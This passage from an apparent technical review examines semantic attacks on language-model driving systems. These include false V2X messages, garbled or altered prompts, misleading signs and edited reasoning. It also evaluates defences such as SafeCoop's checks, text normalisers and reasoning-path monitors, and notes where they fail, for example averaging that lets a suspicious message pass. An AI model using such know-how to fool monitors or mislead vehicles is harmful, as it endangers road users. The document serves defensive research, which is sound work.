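Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that garbled prompts changed Alpamayo 1's reasoning far more often than its path. They used different success criteria for the two rates, but the gap suggests that the path may not depend much on the reasoning. If so, an attacker who corrupts only the reasoning would do little to change how the car drives.

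A model's written reasoning and its planned path can agree without one causing the other. When the cameras show a red light, a model may write that it is stopping and also plan a stop, even if the part that plans the path doesn't use the written reasoning. To test whether the path depends on the reasoning, researchers have to change the reasoning and keep everything else the same.

### How NVIDIA trained reasoning and path to agree

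NVIDIA designed Alpamayo so that its reasoning would shape its path. The action expert, which produces the path, uses the language model's internal record of the images, the car's recent motion and the reasoning. Training on examples alone did not make the reasoning and the path match reliably. In one case, the reasoning correctly had the car stop at a stop sign and then drive on, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed.

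*Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward intended to make the model's path match its reasoning. Software converts the path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't identify an intention. NVIDIA tested this on a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5.

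| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement with path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With a reward for agreement as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With a reward for safety as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasoning improved the explanations but made them agree less with the path, so a convincing explanation can be a poor guide to the path. Rewarding agreement clearly increased it by NVIDIA's measure. However, that measure uses the same kind of matching that the training rewarded, and it shows only that the reasoning and path agree, not that the path depends on the reasoning. The reinforcement learning was also applied to trajectory tokens that the language model writes, while in normal use the action expert produces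 the path, so some of the agreement could be lost.

NVIDIA's other evidence is that models plan better when they are trained to reason. In difficult scenes, the best candidate path had an error of 0.994 m for a model that output only a path and 0.868 m for one that reasoned first. A model that listed simple actions before the path had an error of 0.928 m, so about half of the improvement didn't require a full explanation.

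Learning to explain a scene may simply teach a model to interpret images better, so these gains don't show that the path depends on the text at run time. Guo and Su describe Orion-Lite, a small vision-only model that learned from ORION, a driving VLA with 7 billion parameters. Orion-Lite beat ORION on a driving benchmark without running a language model.

### Contradictory explanations in one scene

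In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' reasoning with explanations that contradicted the scene. The scene, from nuScenes, showed a car accelerating straight through a green light. The five replacements called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If a model followed its reasoning, the five paths would diverge.

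The researchers also hid the camera images, the car's recent motion or both. They tested two driving VLAs, OpenREAD and Alpamayo 1.5, and two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Cosmos-Reason2-8B. The table shows how much the contradictory explanations affected the path.

| What the model still received | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and recent motion | No effect | No effect | No effect |
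| Images only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Recent motion only | Some effect | No effect | Unusable paths |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect | Unusable paths |

OpenREAD was the only model whose trajectory changed with the reasoning, and only when the images were missing. It seems to rely on the text in that case. An attacker would therefore have to disable the cameras as well as alter the reasoning, and losing the cameras would already put the car in serious danger.

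The researchers also removed the reasoning altogether. With images and recent motion available, Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change and OpenREAD's changed slightly. The general-purpose models produced unusable paths, so they needed some text where the reasoning had been, even though its content had not affected their paths.

This evidence is thin because it covers a single scene and the researchers judged the spread of the paths by eye. The Alpamayo 1.5 result is also slightly suspicious. When the model has no images or motion history, an explanation that calls for a turn or an emergency stop should have at least some influence on the path. The inserted text may never have reached the action expert.

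The rest of the benchmark is much larger, with 7,285 questions about causes in traffic scenes. It compares 13 models' answers with their driving. Across the models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and the path error was about −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and driving are largely separate abilities in these models. That may be right, but comparing models can't show whether any one model's path depends on its own reasoning.

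### Edited reasoning in over a thousand scenes

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues published a larger study, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning of four driving VLAs and measured how far each path moved. They used 799 nuScenes scenes with DriveLM's annotations and 349 events from NVIDIA's own driving data, and repeated the tests with three random seeds. The models were AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1.5 and the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA now calls Alpamayo 1.

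Even a harmless rewording can shift a path slightly. The researchers therefore subtracted the shift that a paraphrase caused in the same scene:

effect of an edit = path shift after the edit − path shift after a paraphrase

They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless text of the same length, or changed the driving decision in it. To change the decision, they had another language model rewrite it, negated it with a fixed template, or substituted a decision from a different scene. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when the camera images were blank. The table gives the average shift in metres.

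| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Decision from another scene | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, nuScenes | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA data | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
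| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Missing or meaningless reasoning text changed the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than a different decision did. For Alpamayo 1.5, false decisions had the larger effect. All three kinds moved its path by about half a metre or more, while deleting the reasoning moved it no further than a paraphrase did. The model can evidently plan without its reasoning, even though false reasoning still influences it.

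Manalu and colleagues call the effects small because the largest was only 19% of the effect of blanking the camera images. That is a demanding comparison, since no camera-based model can drive properly without images. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 m on average. A sideways shift of that size could put a car in the next lane, while the same shift forwards would often be harmless. The researchers didn't separate the two directions or measure collisions, so the danger is unclear.

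Alpamayo 1 responded strongly only to the rewritten decision. Alpamayo 1.5's reinforcement learning, which trained it to match its path to its reasoning, may also have made false reasoning more effective. Manalu and colleagues say this training is the only difference between the two models, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a different vision-language model, which could equally explain the models' different responses.

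The researchers then checked whether unedited reasoning described the path correctly. In 187 of the 202 nuScenes scenes where AutoVLA's reasoning gave a left or right direction, its path ended on that side. Yet changing the stated decision hardly moved the path, so the path usually matched the reasoning without depending much on it. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the reasoning and the path.

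Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance. The test probably overstates the true mismatch because it considers only where the path ends. Alpamayo's reasoning often describes a small shift around an obstacle, and the car may return to the middle of its lane before the path ends, or the road may bend the other way. These results appear to contradict NVIDIA's agreement score directly, but NVIDIA's rule uses the steering actions along the path, which suits such manoeuvres better.

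In a final test on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, Manalu and colleagues digitally removed 425 objects, such as stopped trucks, that the models had given as reasons for their actions. The new reasoning never described the removed object as still present, so the explanations respond to what the cameras show. The path did not always match the new explanation. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from moving right around a truck to moving left because of another vehicle, but its path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues do not report how many such cases they found.

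Both studies found that images influence the path far more than the content of the reasoning does, and that Alpamayo 1.5 plans almost the same path without its reasoning. Their results differ on whether false reasoning can move that path. The October result is more convincing because it covers 349 events in the format that Alpamayo normally receives, and because the researchers checked their method by reinserting the model's own reasoning. A shift of half a metre might also be hard to see in the plots that Chembu and colleagues used. The path therefore most likely does depend on the reasoning, but only weakly.

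### Text that can still change the path

Neither study tested a text-only predictor such as LC-LLM, which has no images that could outweigh a false statement. Its predicted path must depend on its input text but may not depend on the reasoning it writes. The variant that Wang and Liu trained to reason before answering could still predict the path directly from the scene description, and they did not test this by editing the reasoning separately.

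In a driving VLA, the camera images and the car's recent motion also affect the planned path, so they can counteract false reasoning. If the path planner doesn't receive the written reasoning, an attack on the reasoning alone can't change the path. Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive from their study because its planner is built this way.

An attacker would also find it hard to alter the reasoning directly. Both research teams inserted text at a point inside the model that outsiders normally can't reach. A real attacker would have to change an input, such as a command, a message or a sign, and hope that the reasoning changes as a result. But the input can also affect the trajectory directly, so an attack could still work even if the trajectory depends only weakly on the reasoning.

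*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with and without certain kinds of information. Planning scores barely changed when the written reasoning was left out, but fell sharply without the car's own motion and the navigation information. According to Manalu and colleagues, the models received the motion and navigation information as text. A false speed or route would therefore corrupt an input these models rely on heavily, although the study removed this information and did not falsify it.

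Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that garbled navigation commands also sometimes made Alpamayo 1.5 produce a wrong path, and that within 100 attempts they changed the planned action in the model's reasoning in 38% of scenes. Text input can affect the path without going through the reasoning, so the path may change even when the explanation does not.

*CausalDriveBench* includes a related test in which the prompt describes a change to the scene, for example that a green light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed essentially the same in 34% of 1,000 cases, compared with 99% for ORION. Alpamayo's path changed appropriately in only 17% of cases, so the text often affected the path but seldom in the right way. Some of the changes may have another cause, because 791 of the cases also asked for a path starting at an earlier moment than usual.

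## Choosing and testing defences

False text can change a car's path even when the model's written reasoning looks normal, so monitoring the reasoning isn't enough. Developers can also check a message when it arrives, the text before the model reads it, the forecast and the final path. Each check misses some attacks. None of the published tests below used an attacker who had adapted to the defence.

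### Signatures

A V2X signature shows who sent a message but not whether the message is true, so Dewangan and Msahli assume that some attackers sign their malicious messages correctly.

A replayed message also keeps its valid signature. Gao and colleagues recommend timestamps and sequence numbers to detect old messages. The signature must cover both, or an attacker could change them.

Signatures can also protect stored text. In Dewangan and Msahli's design, the language model retrieves documents only from a signed collection. This would stop an outsider from planting an example there, but a car could still record a misleading scene and store it as genuine experience. Road signs and spoken commands have no signatures to check.

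### Cleaning and filtering the text

Teymoorianfard and colleagues repair garbled prompts with fixed rules. Their normaliser converts the text to lower case, deletes everything except letters, digits and spaces, and tidies the spacing. It then replaces misspelt words with close matches from a small vocabulary and restores basic formatting. They decided against using a language model for this because it would be too slow.

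On Alpamayo 1, the normaliser cut the overall success rate of attacks on the reasoning from 0.836 to 0.428 and added almost no delay. A rate of 0.428 is still high for a defence designed for this kind of corruption, though some of the remaining successes may be ordinary variation in the model's output.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues acknowledge that the normaliser does not address adaptive attacks, changes of meaning or attacks through the camera. If an attacker replaces "left" with "right", every word is still spelt correctly, so the normaliser has nothing to repair.

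The rules would also damage some kinds of text. Navigation commands contain street names that a small vocabulary would not include. In a scene description like LC-LLM's, deleting punctuation would turn a speed of 78.52 into 7852 and remove the minus sign that distinguishes right from left, unless the final step restored the punctuation. The default prompt needs no repair, because software can compare it with a stored copy.

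Dewangan and Msahli use a longer chain of filters for text at roadside units and control centres. Rules block suspicious phrases and encodings, and a small classifier scores the risk. The main language model must answer in a fixed format that software can check. Several judges then vote on the proposed action. They see only fields such as the action type and risk score, not the attacker's text.

The full chain accepted none of 500 two-step attacks, but the benefit is unclear because the paper's figures for unprotected models conflict. One passage reports only 3 failures without protection in the same 500 trials, so the difference could be chance. Another implies that one unprotected model failed about a third of the time. The design excludes vehicle control, so nobody has tested it on a motion predictor. A filter of this kind would probably miss a calm, plausible report that a lane is closed,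 because nothing in the wording is suspicious.

### SafeCoop's three checks

Gao and colleagues' defence compares messages with other evidence as well as examining their content. Three language-model checks run in parallel and score each sender from 1 to 5, where a higher score means more suspicious:

1. The content check looks for harmful information and malicious intent. It scores each relevant field of the message and keeps the highest score.
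2. The perception check converts the message to the receiver's viewpoint and compares it with the front camera image, allowing for things the camera can't see. It also keeps the highest score.
3. The agreement check compares the message with those from all other senders, with the receiving car's own description, and with the same sender's earlier messages. It averages the three results.

The defence then averages the three scores and discards the sender's messages if the result is above 2.5:

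suspicion = (content + perception + agreement) / 3

Suppose a message scores 4 for content, 2 for perception and 1 for agreement. The average is 2.33, so the message passes despite its suspicious content score. A message with the maximum content score of 5 would also pass if the other two scores were 1. Gao and colleagues keep the highest score within each of the first two checks because one dangerous field should be enough to flag a sender, but averaging the three checks lets low scores offset a high one.

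Averaging hides replayed messages the most. If a message conflicts only with the sender's earlier ones, that comparison might score 5 and everything else 1. The agreement score would then be 2.33 and the final score only 1.44. This may partly explain why the defence detected delayed and replayed messages so poorly, although Gao and colleagues attribute the poor detection to subtle differences in timing and the models' weak reasoning about time.

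| Attack | Driving score without defence | With defence | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed or replayed messages | 42.30% | 46.26% | 33.43% |
| False content | 30.31% | 51.27% | 62.25% |
| False content and forged identities | 35.13% | 52.62% | 67.32% |

When messages contained false content, the defence recovered about four fifths of the lost driving score. It must have kept many useful messages, because cars that received none scored only 34.72%. Most of the gain came from cars completing more of their routes. Collisions with other vehicles fell only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.49 per kilometre.

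The best F1 in the main tests, which used GPT-4.1 for the checks, was 67.32%. At that score, if precision and recall were equal, about a third of the alarms would be false and the defence would miss about a third of the attackers. On the same attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 74.65%, while GPT-4.1-mini, the model that drove the cars, reached 14.48%. A driving model may therefore be poor at checking the messages it receives.

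When attackers forged identities, the content check alone raised the driving score from 35.13% to 49.29%, and the other two checks added about 3 points. These results may overstate how good the defence is, because some of the attack messages advised breaking traffic rules, which a language model can recognise from the wording alone. Only the other two checks could detect a plausible lie about the road, and they would work poorly if the place described was out of sight and most of the senders were forged.

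### Checking the physics

A false number may look normal in the text but conflict with later measurements. In Wang and Liu's example prompt, the car at the left rear is 60 m away and closing at 3.7 m/s. If an attacker lowered its reported speed by 10%, it would appear to be closing at only 1.1 m/s. After one second the gap would have shrunk by almost 4 m, not the expected 1 m or so, and simple software could detect the mismatch. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to falsify both speed and distance consistently over time. This example is hypothetical, and neither Wang and Liu nor Peng and colleagues tested such a check.

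Yang and colleagues propose a similar check on the forecast. A predicted lane change implies that the vehicle's sideways speed will increase and that it will soon reach the lane line. Software can calculate both and compare them with a simple motion model:

time to lane line = sideways distance to the line / sideways speed

In the same prompt, the predicted car drifts left at 2.05 km/h, or 0.57 m/s. If it is 1.8 m wide and centred in a 3.75 m lane, its left side is about 0.98 m from the left lane line and will reach it in 1.7 seconds. That supports a forecast of a left lane change. At 0.05 m/s, it would take almost 20 seconds, so a forecast that the car will cross the line within four seconds would look doubtful.

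A falsely predicted lane change can still be physically possible. A car with no initial sideways drift can move one lane over in four seconds with a sideways acceleration of about 0.9 m/s², which is easy for an ordinary car. A check that rejects only impossible motion would therefore accept most false lane changes. A stricter check that expects the current drift to continue would catch more of them, but it would also reject correct early forecasts, which are LC-LLM's main advantage. Yang and colleagues ran no experiment, so there is no measured threshold to recommend.

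### Comparing the path with the reasoning

Another check tests whether a driving VLA's path carries out the manoeuvre described in its reasoning. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) took 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 and excluded 50 whose reasoning was unreliable, usually because it misdescribed the scene. In 26 of the remaining 100, the path did not match the reasoning.

Language models judged whether the path matched the reasoning. When given only the path's coordinates, they often mistook a bend in the road for a sideways manoeuvre. In one case, the reasoning said the car would move left within its lane, and it did, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. Giving the judges the distance from the lane centre as well raised the F1 score of the best one, Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.61 to 0.82. With this information, it found 21 of the 26 mismatches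 and raised 4 false alarms.

Mismatches between the reasoning and the path were a useful but imperfect warning of danger. The best judge flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Yu and colleagues did not test the check under attack. It could help if an attack changed only the reasoning or only the path, but it would miss a false report that changed both to match. The check also needs a detailed map, and people had to remove the unreliable reasoning by hand, which is impossible in a moving car.

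Chain-of-thought itself gave only partial protection in Wang and Liu's test, because it reduced false alarms but not missed lane changes.

### A second predictor

Yang and colleagues also suggest running conventional predictors in parallel with the language model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this defence against semantic attacks. Its value depends on where the conventional predictors get their data. A false radio message can't affect a predictor that uses only tracks from the car's own sensors, but a predictor that receives the same falsified speed as the language model may make the same mistake.

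Developers would also have to decide what the car does when the predictors disagree. This would happen often in normal driving, particularly several seconds before a lane change. Always following the conventional predictor would mean ignoring LC-LLM's better early forecasts. Planning for both forecasts seems safer, but it would cause some unnecessary braking.

### An independent collision check

The last check compares the car's planned path with the objects around it. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that such checks need an accurate forecast of how other road users will move. If that forecast comes from the model under attack, the check isn't independent.

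That paper proposes using a vision-language model as a monitor, which receives the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it. The developer sets a maximum probability that the monitor will miss an unsafe path. Such guarantees usually assume that new scenes resemble those used to calibrate the monitor, but an attacker can create scenes that don't. A misleading sign would also appear in the monitor's image.

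Simple collision rules can make driving worse and still miss unsafe paths. In *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a version of LMDrive braked hard whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds. Across 16 simulated routes, each driven five times without an attack, this rule lowered the driving score from 32.49 to 22.02. False alarms made the car stop and restart until some runs timed out. In Yu and colleagues' test, a rule raised an alarm if anyone was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It caught four of the nine unsafe paths but also flagged 33 of the 91 safe ones. Both rules are crude, and more refined collision checks may do much better.

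Li and colleagues also tested a monitor that switches to a rule-based planner if the car gets stuck or its path conflicts with the navigation command. It never switched in 96 runs, so the fallback remains untested. The monitor would also miss a false command, because a car that obeys a false command to turn left is following a path that matches the command. The monitor also limits steering and throttle at all times. When the model had more detailed scene descriptions, these limits reduced the driving score from 40.45 to 35.74, probably by interrupting evasive turns.

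A fallback needs its own safety test. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for recovering from unsafe plans, a new path must pass verification before the car follows it. If no path passes, the car falls back to conservative braking, which doesn't have the same assurance. An attacker could trigger this fallback to stop the car.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence may stop every attack its developer collected and still fail against somebody who has read how it works. The tester should assume that the attacker knows the rules, models and thresholds, and should search for inputs that do harm and still pass. For SafeCoop, the search would be:

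maximise the loss in driving score, subject to suspicion ≤ 2.5

To test a normaliser, the tester should run each candidate input through it before giving the input to the driving model, so that the search favours changes that survive cleaning. To test parallel predictors, the search should reward inputs that mislead both predictors in the same direction.

Random errors are a poor substitute for deliberately chosen ones in testing. Li and colleagues gave LMDrive detailed scene descriptions, then added random distance errors of typically 5 m and speed errors of up to 30%, and left out 20% of road users. The driving score rose from 42.3 with accurate descriptions to 45.1 with these errors, so the system looked very robust. But in Wang and Liu's test, random changes also did no overall harm, while chosen ones clearly did.

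Tests should give the attacker the same number of attempts with and without the defence. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that success rose with the number of attempts, so testers should report the success rate for each number of attempts. A defence that slows the search without stopping it helps only against attackers who can't practise in advance.

A complete test needs five runs. The table shows which of them Gao and colleagues reported for false content.

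| Defence | Attack | What the run shows | SafeCoop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Normal performance | 55.94% |
| On | None | Cost of false alarms | Not reported |
| Off | Original | Damage without protection | 30.31% |
| On | Original | Benefit against a known attack | 51.27% |
| On | Adapted to the defence | Benefit against an informed attacker | Not reported |

### Counting delay and false alarms

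Even an accurate check can be useless if it is too slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that the time spent diagnosing a problem may cause the collision. The table shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during each reported delay.

| Check | Delay | Distance | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewangan and Msahli's filters | 0.118 s (95th percentile) | 1.6 m | 2.7% of harmless inputs |
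| SafeCoop with GPT-4.1 | 0.98 s | 14 m | Not reported |
| Path and reasoning, Jev 1.14 as judge | 0.10 s (median) | 1.4 m | 22 of 74 matching paths |
| Path and reasoning, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judge | 3.75 s (median) | 52 m | 7 of 74 matching paths |

Gao and colleagues say that real-time use requires responses in 20 to 500 milliseconds, and none of their models was fast enough. The improved driving scores don't account for this delay. Faster checks are usually less accurate, and the faster of Yu and colleagues' two judges raised three times as many false alarms. Yu and colleagues did not measure the delay of their most accurate judge. To limit the problem, the car can drive on its own sensors while a slow check examines a message, and use the message only if it passes in time.

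Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 inputs is hostile. Dewangan and Msahli's classifier misses 2% of hostile inputs and wrongly blocks 2.7% of harmless ones, so it would raise about 270 false alarms for each real attack it caught. Frequent planning adds to the problem for checks on the path. Yu and colleagues' best judge wrongly flagged 4 of 74 matching paths. At ten plans a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every two seconds, although the alarms would probably come in clusters.

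With a small open model as judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but cut the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%. The right balance depends on what an alarm triggers. A sensitive threshold is reasonable if the system only logs a suspicious plan or ignores one message, since a false alarm then does little harm, but emergency braking needs much stronger evidence.

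### What the regulations require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, and must assess the risks to each vehicle type, take proportionate measures to reduce them, test those measures and monitor for attacks after sale. The regulation lists threats such as malicious V2X messages, forged identities and manipulated sensor information, and measures such as verifying that messages are authentic and unaltered. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, covers much of this work. It describes how to identify what needs protection, trace possible attacks, rate their feasibility and impact, and decide how to treat each risk, including risks from suppliers. Neither document, as originally published, names language models, requires a check that a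 correctly signed message is true, or sets a maximum attack success rate. But the duty to assess risks is broad enough to cover a predictor that reads messages, signs or commands, so a manufacturer would find it hard to justify omitting semantic attacks. Manufacturers should check both texts for later amendments.

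## How semantic attacks differ from sensor attacks

A manufacturer that already tests its cars against sensor attacks needs to know how much of that work also covers semantic ones. Yang and colleagues make the strongest case that it covers little. Their commentary of April 2026 contrasts language models with the neural networks in conventional perception and prediction, and describes the language models' weaknesses as "qualitatively different". They make three claims:

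- An attacker can mislead a language model through text without disturbing any sensor signal.
- Language models combine many kinds of evidence over longer periods, so an attacker has more ways to build up a consistent but false picture.
- Their errors are wrong interpretations, which may leave no numerical anomaly for a conventional check to find.

The commentary reports no experiment, so the claims depend on what other researchers have measured.

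### Misleading a model without touching its sensors

This is true of any model that reads text from outside the car. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, false messages cut the share of the route completed from 72% to 43% while every camera worked correctly.

Not all language-model predictors read text. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes one model that turns recorded paths into written questions and another that follows written instructions. It also describes Traj-LLM, which Yang and colleagues cite as part of a trend that worries them. *Traj-LLM* (2024) presents the absence of a handwritten prompt as its main novelty. An attacker would have no sentence to alter and would have to falsify the vehicle tracks, as with a conventional predictor.

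Attackers can also mislead conventional cars without touching their sensors. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated 1,870 vehicles that exchange standard radio messages. The 374 attackers among them used 76 kinds of attack, such as false speeds, replayed messages, ghost vehicles and invented emergency braking. Ordinary safety software in 150 other vehicles used the messages to choose a speed. The 76 kinds of attack fall into nine groups, and every group led that software to request speeds based on falsified messages. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then truthfully broadcast its new movement, which influenced another vehicle.

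Such reactions were more likely in this experiment than they would be on a real road, because Gaber and colleagues switched off message signatures and, while the safety software was in control, the simulator's own check for a safe following speed. The experiment still shows that a false report can affect a car through its meaning even if the car has no language model.

Language lets an attacker express a much wider range of things. A standard message can report a speed or an emergency stop, but it has no field for an order to abandon the task. In the test by Liao and colleagues, that order made 51% of RoboDriveVLM's outputs unusable. An attacker also cannot reword a coded warning, whereas rewording true warnings led to collisions in 26% of runs in the LANTERN study.

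### Combining evidence over time

Existing predictors give little support to the claim about longer periods. LC-LLM's prompt covers only two seconds of movement, while the five conventional predictors that Salehi and colleagues tested receive five seconds and the road layout. One of them, DeMo++, also uses its own earlier predictions.

Conventional predictors are also open to attacks that work over time, such as the cardboard attack, which relies on false movement between frames.

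The claim fits agents with long-term memory better. A single stored note made one assistant choose much lower speeds, and the effect could last until someone deleted the note.

Yang and colleagues also warn of gradual attacks that make the model's parameters drift. Such an attack would work only if the car kept training its model on what it receives, because messages do not change a model's parameters once training has ended. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of attack on a language-model predictor.

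### Wrong interpretations and the traces they leave

Conventional predictors also mistake one manoeuvre for another, as when cardboard made a parked car seem about to pull out. DeMo, another predictor in Salehi's test, has a separate component for intentions such as going straight or turning left, so it can misjudge an intention without using language.

Sensor errors can also cause semantic errors in a language model. In an example from Yang and colleagues, slight changes to an image make the model mistake stopping for driving. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured a similar effect in *Lost in Fog* by adding natural disturbances (noise, fog or extreme brightness) to the camera images of Alpamayo R1 in 1,996 recorded scenes. The model's written reasoning changed in 17% to 53% of scenes, depending on the disturbance.

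Many of those changes were probably trivial, because Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed. The faintest noise changed 18% of explanations but had no measurable effect on accuracy. Still, the path moved 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same. The reported distances, 21.8 m and 4.1 m, appear to combine all 64 points of the path as a root sum of squares. If every point moved equally, that would be about 2.7 m and 0.5 m per point.

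A changed explanation could therefore serve as a warning of a sensor fault. However, the test compared each explanation with the one for the clean image, which a car in real fog does not have.

Whether a semantic attack leaves a numerical trace depends mostly on the false statement. Simple software can detect a missing path, or a false speed that conflicts with the measured distance. But a false report of a closed lane beyond the next bend may not conflict with anything the car can measure, and Yang and colleagues are probably right about such cases.

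Their other claim, that conventional checks can detect traditional attacks, is less convincing because one of the two papers they cite for it is about stealthy attacks on sensors.

### The case that the difference is small

The false number in the test by Wang and Liu could have come from a tampered radar or a radio message. The two routes differ only in what happens before the number reaches the model, such as who can send it and which checks it has to pass.

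A misleading sign only works if the camera captures it, so it has some of the same physical limits as a printed patch. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) examines how font size, rotation, blur and contrast affect attacks that use text in images.

Driving software without a language model also acts on the meaning of road markings and signs. Wang and colleagues mention that researchers at Tencent fooled the lane detection in Tesla's Autopilot with irregular road markings. A conventional car that recognises speed-limit signs would presumably obey a convincing fake.

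Images can also affect a driving VLA's path far more than words do. Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's path about five times as far as a false decision in its reasoning did. Protecting such a model's cameras may therefore be more urgent than protecting its reasoning, although false commands are a separate danger.

Image attacks seem to work about equally well on driving systems with and without a language model. Zeng, He and colleagues used an image generator to make subtle changes to camera images in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Their attack succeeded in 88% of ordinary scenes against TransFuser, a conventional network, and in 87% of daytime scenes against SimLingo, a driving VLA. An attack counted as successful if the vehicle collided with something, left the road or strayed too far from its lane.

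The close match could be a coincidence, because Zeng and colleagues tested each model on a different dataset. Another attack in the same study, PerC-AL, succeeded in 97% of the TransFuser scenes but only 71% of the SimLingo scenes.

The best evidence that language models are more vulnerable than conventional networks comes from forecasting traffic volume rather than vehicle motion. In that task, GPT-4 was much easier to mislead than two conventional networks, but the gap was much smaller for Llama 2.

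### The two kinds of attack side by side

In the table, "measured" means an experiment supports the entry, and "argued" means the entry follows from how the systems work. "Untested" means the effect is plausible but nobody appears to have checked it on a language-model predictor. The numbers come from different models and scenes, so they don't show which kind of attack is stronger.

| | Semantic attack | Sensor attack |
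|---|---|---|
| Access | Argued: a roadside spot for a sign, valid credentials for a message, a software break-in for a command | Measured: cardboard beside a parked car. Argued: access to the camera feed for pixel changes |
| What is changed | Measured: a statement, an instruction or just the wording | Measured: pixels, or the points that LiDAR records |
| Physical limits | Measured: a sign's colours can decide whether it works. Argued: radio range limits messages | Measured: moving each cardboard sheet by 10 cm cut success from 18 of 20 runs to 3 of 5 |
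| Knowledge and queries | Measured: no search for a false message, about 55 queries for one false number | Measured: up to 2,000 queries for cardboard, at least 6,000 for a patch |
| Duration | Argued: seconds for a message, until deletion for a stored example | Measured: the effect of cardboard fades once the car has passed |
| Reach | Untested: every receiver in range, or a whole fleet with a shared memory | Argued: usually one car at a time |
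| Transfer to other models | Measured: sign text chosen in advance succeeded in up to 98% of tests across ten models. Untested: effect on predicted paths | Measured: cardboard fell from 64% to 26%, and pixel changes had almost no effect on a different model family |
| Form of error | Measured: wrong manoeuvres, unfinished routes, missing paths | Measured: wrong manoeuvres, sudden braking in the plan, overlooked pedestrians |
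| Traces left | Measured: missing paths after an injected instruction. Argued: none after a plausible lie about a place out of sight | Measured: changed reasoning in 17% to 53% of scenes with degraded images |
| Suitable defence | Measured: comparing messages with other evidence recovered about four fifths of the lost driving score | Measured: image filters undid 54% to 81% of a pixel attack |

Semantic and sensor attacks seem most alike in the errors they cause, and differ more in the access and preparation they require and in how many cars they can reach. Somebody with a valid radio unit can send a false message without studying the model, and several cars may receive it. The difference in reach may matter most to a manufacturer, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Gao's simulation had only four connected vehicles per scenario, and Gaber's much larger simulation had no language models.

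Semantic attacks can also slow a model down. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for too long. A printed patch might do the same to a model that writes out its reasoning.

How well an attack designed for one model works on others varies too much within each kind of attack to distinguish semantic attacks from sensor attacks. *STEP* (2025) compared conventional trajectory predictors and found that false movements designed for other models barely affected the ADAPT model, especially when they shifted positions by no more than half a metre.

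Defences for numerical data do not carry over easily to text. Randomized smoothing, for example, combines forecasts from many slightly altered copies of the input. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) found that this consistently reduced errors under attack, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean data. Smoothing should help when a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the forecast. It would help much less against a false speed, because the speeds in the altered copies would all be close to the false one. Small alterations also would not change a false "closed" back to "open".

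Retraining has a similar limit. When Salehi and colleagues retrained conventional predictors on noisy data, errors rose by at most 1.2 times at the noise levels used in training. Cleaning the input with a Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing measured tracks, still let errors rise by up to four times. Neither result shows that a predictor can recognise deliberately false information.

Some sensor-like attacks also resist the usual filters, which undid only 19% to 36% of MIRAGE's effect.

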